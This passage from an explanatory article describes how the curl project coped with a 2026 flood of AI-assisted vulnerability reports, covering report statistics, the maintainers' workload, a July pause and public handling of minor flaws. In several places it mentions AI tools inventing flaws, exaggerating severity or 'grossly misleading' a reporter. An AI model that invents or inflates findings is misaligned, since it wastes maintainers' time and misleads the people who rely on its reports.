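The table can't be used to rank the tools, because each scanned a different version of curl after earlier fixes. The team had also become stricter by November about what counted as a vulnerability. Stenberg had said in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that he would reject more claims about flaws that harmed no actual user, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as LOW vulnerabilities a year earlier.

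Still, 41 of the 45 claims pointed to a real defect. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. In *ignore the slop*, he made the same complaint about AI-assisted reports in general and noted that human reporters get this wrong too. He also found the texts far too long, even for simple issues, and many of the problems were theoretical and had never affected a user. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

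### AI in curl's own development

Stenberg praised the lists from Rogers and Fort in October 2025, but at the time he used no AI in his own development work apart from occasional small experiments. He had not found it productive, and the tools seemed to make him use an editor he disliked. He had also tried GitHub Copilot to review proposed code changes and found it mostly underwhelming.

By May 2026 curl was using both Copilot and a tool from Augment Code for these reviews. Stenberg wrote that the tools regularly found problems that the developers then fixed, and that the code would be worse without them. People still review every change.

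He has remained more doubtful about code that AI writes. In May he noted that an AI tool can often suggest a patch, but it is usually not a complete fix. In November a few of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Aisle reports more success, with generated fixes for three of its six June vulnerabilities.

One of the 2025 reports described how curl inserted users' text into Telnet messages without doubling the byte 255, which marks the start of a Telnet command. The developers made curl reject the byte instead of doubling it, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it there.

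Stenberg has also acknowledged ethical objections to AI, including its environmental impact and its use of other people's code for training. He left those objections unresolved in 2025. A year later he argued that refusing to fix a real vulnerability because AI found it would betray curl's users, whatever one thinks of the technology.

In autumn 2026, two projects appeared that had used AI to rewrite curl from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. One reportedly cost 8,600 dollars. Stenberg answered in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that writing the code once had never been the hard part, and that the AI agents had curl's documentation and thousands of tests to work from. By his count, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far that year. The agents took a little over three weeks to convert the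 code, and in that time curl's developers fixed about 200 bugs that the Rust version still had.

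## The 2026 flood of accurate reports and curl's response

After curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, without rewards, it no longer received many invented reports. Seven weeks later, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem but the project was receiving more reports than ever. They arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, the same share as before the slop, and a much larger share than before described ordinary bugs.

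In November Stenberg said that about 43% of reports so far that year had described ordinary bugs. Adding the two figures suggests that nearly six in ten reports pointed to a real defect, compared with about a third in his January 2024 accounting, though the sum is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. Stenberg could tell from the phrasing and from duplicates so detailed that he did not think humans could have written them independently. He later attributed the duplicates to several people running the same tools.

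He also asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend. People from 27 projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and git. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen the trend were probably more likely to answer. Even so, curl's own changes are unlikely to have caused the wave of accurate reports if so many other projects had it too. The 27 also included Ruby, one of the bounty programmes where the number of reports had stayed mostly flat while curl's rose.

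### Possible causes of the end of slop

The end of the rewards, the two changes of platform and the improvement in AI tools could each have reduced the slop.

Stenberg credits the tools, which were already producing good reports before the bounty ended. In *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, he wrote that all three vulnerabilities awaiting release had come from AI-powered tools. But two of the six reports that arrived that week were clearly slop. So some people kept sending invented flaws for some time after better tools were available. The slop would stop only when those people switched to better tools or gave up.

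Losing the reward may have made some of them give up, since people who submit guesses for money have no reason to continue without it, but it cannot explain why the total number of reports doubled. The platform is the weakest explanation, because curl used HackerOne in both January and March, and slop was common in January but rare in March. At most, the two moves may have made some habitual senders stop.

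curl's data cannot separate these causes because the project never received reports with the new tools and the old rewards at the same time. A better test would be a project that kept paying throughout the spring and counted its slop.

### Report numbers from April to October

The table combines counts from Stenberg's newsletters and *The pressure*. The last column starts again after each release.

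| Date in 2026 | Reports arriving | Vulnerabilities awaiting release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 7 in the week | 3 |
| 18 April | one every 20 hours | 6 |
| 18 May | 18 within 24 hours the previous Thursday | 7 |
| 26 May | more than one a day | 12 |
| 8 August | 7 in the week | 2 |
| 24 October | about 10 a day | 13 |

The 18 reports in May arrived on a single day, a Swedish public holiday. Two years earlier, curl would have received that many in two months, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. AISLE (2026) attributed the spring's flood to Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan, which it said had set off a wave of research. That explanation fits the timing of the 18 reports, which came three days after the post, but the rate of reports had already doubled by April.

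Reports slowed briefly in mid-June and then picked up again. The team accepted no reports in July. When it reopened the HackerOne form on 3 August, the first report arrived 30 minutes later, but the backlog the team had feared did not appear. On 14 August, Stenberg wrote that reports were still infrequent and that the team was happy. Some slop still arrived, and that same day he banned a reporter whose AI had "grossly misled" him.

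The quiet period ended with Aisle's scan in late August. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026, the team again had a long queue of reports, mostly from Aisle, although it had just published ten vulnerabilities with curl 8.22.0. The tools had therefore not run out of flaws to find during the August lull. The highest sustained rate came in October, when about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days.

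Stenberg kept raising his forecast for the year. In April he expected close to 50 published vulnerabilities. *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026 put the number at about 60, and the next issue at more than 70. The team had confirmed 81 by mid-November.

Stenberg expects the flood to end eventually but could not say whether that would take six months or four years. In *Daniel's week* of 26 June 2026, he proposed watching the median age of newly reported vulnerabilities. If the tools had found most of the old flaws, new reports would mainly concern recent code and the median would drop sharply. In June it was still over six years.

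### The work behind an accurate report

The team only has to refute a false report, whereas an accurate one needs a severity rating, a patch and an advisory. Stenberg noted in *The pressure* that someone also has to find out when the flaw entered the code.

In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) asked reporters to find the earliest curl version in which they could trigger the flaw, because users need to know whether their version is affected. Reporters can do this by bisecting, which means repeatedly testing a version in the middle of the possible range and discarding half the range. He also asked them to stay available after submitting, because the team wants to agree with them on the severity and the patch.

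In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a 6 October meeting of the Swedish internet company Netnod, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each issue takes hours to days of work and noted that higher-quality reports take longer. Fixing a flaw is usually quick once the team has confirmed it. His September charts covered the time between reports, the slop rate and the confirmed rate, and he described the trend as a steady flow of reports with little slop.

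Stenberg estimated in 2025 that a report took three or four people half an hour each. At that rate, the ten reports a day at the October peak would have taken 15 to 20 person-hours daily, not counting time spent writing patches or advisories.

Accurate reports are still a better use of that time, since they lead to a fix more often. The total workload grows because there are so many more of them, and because each confirmed flaw needs a patch and an advisory.

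Finding flaws, by contrast, has become cheap. One slide quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, the company estimated that reviewing them would cost 128,000 dollars, about 400 times as much. The exact ratio means little because Contrast Security assumed the 30 minutes and sells security products, but curl faces the same imbalance.

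### Overload, funding and a month off

Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, plus a few more hours late each night. By May 2026 he was working more than ever and spending almost all of his days on security reports. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he thought he might soon have to reduce them. He also worried about his teammates. If they handled reports more slowly than new ones arrived, the list of possible vulnerabilities would grow, and he found having such a list mentally taxing in itself.

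Other work suffered. In June, Stenberg apologised on curl's mailing list for not having merged more of the code changes that contributors had submitted.

Stenberg asked companies that build curl into commercial products to buy support contracts, so the project could pay more developers. curl has no parent company or foundation, which gives it freedom but leaves it short of resources. He did not expect much to change. He even envied projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then received money for full-time staff.

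In June, Stenberg thanked Automattic and CodeRabbit for sponsoring curl with $1,000 a month, far less than a developer's salary. He also sells older curl releases with security fixes added. This brings in income but also adds work, as the three he prepared in October needed 55 patches.

The team got the most relief from pausing vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would not handle any in July, whether they came through HackerOne or by email. After the break, he wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to features, documentation and neglected parts of the code.

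The pause carried some risk. Organisations that assign their own CVE numbers, as curl does, must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg accepted that the body above curl might have to step in, but it never had to. He could not rule out that attackers had benefited from the pause, though that would have surprised him.

Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers throughout July, but no company signed up. He concluded that commercial users were not worried. But many of them may never have heard about the pause, or may not know how much they depend on curl.

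### The severity of the findings and curl 8.23.0

Until September, every vulnerability the team confirmed in 2026 was rated LOW or MEDIUM in severity. In May, Stenberg took comfort in the absence of more serious findings. He said in his October slides that new findings tended to be less serious, but also listed "vulnerability-chaining", in which an attacker combines several flaws, among the dangers.

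curl 8.23.0, released on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a new record for a single release. One of them was the HIGH flaw in HTTP/2 uploads that Luna Tong had found with Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg described the others then awaiting release as less serious.

Modern operating systems make such an attack difficult by placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker does not know where to direct the program. But while shutting down, libcurl sent the malicious server a request containing details of its memory that revealed these addresses, and the server could use them to construct its reply. Tong gave the team a complete environment for reproducing the attack.

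Although a real attack was unlikely to succeed, the flaw is a good reason to assess every report. A team that set reports aside because nearly all were minor could have missed the flaw.

The team had stopped assessing reports for a few days to prepare the release. By 16 October 2026, two days after the release, it had already confirmed five more vulnerabilities, according to that date's issue of the newsletter *Daniel's week*. The same issue mentioned that Daniel Gustafsson had left the security team, but did not link his departure to the workload.

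### Handling minor vulnerabilities in public

The burst of ten reports a day led Stenberg to change how curl handles them. Since 26 October, reporters have had to submit LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub, while HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private on HackerOne. Anyone unsure of the severity can still ask on HackerOne, and the team closes and publishes the report if the vulnerability turns out to be LOW or MEDIUM. Stenberg wrote that the key maintainers were all overloaded and that curl had to act to survive.

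On GitHub, a maintainer first labels the report ASSESS, and anyone can comment on whether it describes a vulnerability. The team then changes the label to NONE, LOW or MEDIUM, and can reconsider if someone objects convincingly. Developers fix a confirmed flaw as soon as they can and draft its advisory in public. They add the details to the CVE catalogue only when they release a version with the fix, which is when most users and scanning tools learn of the flaw.

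Stenberg acknowledged that each report would take as much work as before, but he hoped that more people would share that work. Whenever curl announced new vulnerabilities, people used AI to search the fixes for omissions and the code for similar mistakes, and he preferred that they do so before a release. Linux distributions, which package curl for their users, could also prepare their updates sooner.

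Attackers can read the reports too. curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks, so a flaw reported just after a release could be public for almost two months before the fix ships. Stenberg called the longer exposure unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it. He limited the policy to flaws that are "not terrible".

A reporter might also mistake a HIGH vulnerability for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considered this unlikely because reporters almost never understate their findings, and it could also have happened under the old rules. OSS-Scanner's November reports fit this pattern, since the team lowered the only MEDIUM rating to LOW. But a serious flaw can look minor until someone works out how to exploit it. Attacking the HTTP/2 upload flaw would most likely cause a crash, and a reporter who had seen only the crash might have reported the flaw publicly.

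The team discussed dismissing all vulnerabilities rated LOW. Stenberg explained that this would not work because, if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal to the CVE programme and someone else will assign one. curl can still reject claims that it does not consider vulnerabilities. In November 2025 it refused a number for one such claim, and the programme sided with curl in June 2026, although Stenberg found the process opaque.

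curl is therefore gradually raising its requirements for a LOW rating, to exclude flaws that harm no actual user. Stenberg gave the example of AI models that try strange combinations of libcurl's options until something unexpected happens. Hardly anyone would use such a combination, or else it fails every time, so a programmer would notice at once. The team now treats more of these cases as just bugs, which saves it from publishing an advisory that users all over the world would have to act on.

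This test is hard to apply because rejecting a claim as unrealistic requires the team to guess how people use a library with billions of installations. Four months earlier, he had written in *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) that the team could not consider how people use curl when setting a severity, because it does not know. Public assessment may help, since someone who uses the combination can object.

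In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg reported a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month. His slides of 6 October had still described the flood as limited to vulnerability reports. Some of the pull requests were poor, and many came with long generated explanations. He suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes they were proposing. curl now allows each person only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

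### The call to "ignore the slop"

Some people suggest ignoring the AI reports. Many of these people oppose AI on ethical grounds and call anything made with its help slop, even if it is accurate. They urge Stenberg not to let "big AI" control the project, presumably because the companies' tools now largely determine how its maintainers spend their time. Others suggest ignoring the reports as a way to cope.

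Stenberg answered in October that this would betray curl's users. It would also mean ignoring practically all reports, because every one of the hundreds curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Attackers can run the same tools, as he had warned in April, so the flaws would not stay hidden.

Stenberg agreed that no law obliges an open source project to fix its flaws. But some of curl's maintainers sell support that includes secure releases, so they have contracts to honour. Those customers chose curl because of its record. He shared part of the critics' irritation and wished reporters would at least write a short paragraph of their own above the AI's long text.

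During the July pause, curl ignored every report for a month without any known harm, but the team then reopened the form, so people could submit what they had found. Permanently refusing AI-assisted reports would leave real flaws unfixed, including any as serious as the one in the HTTP/2 upload code.
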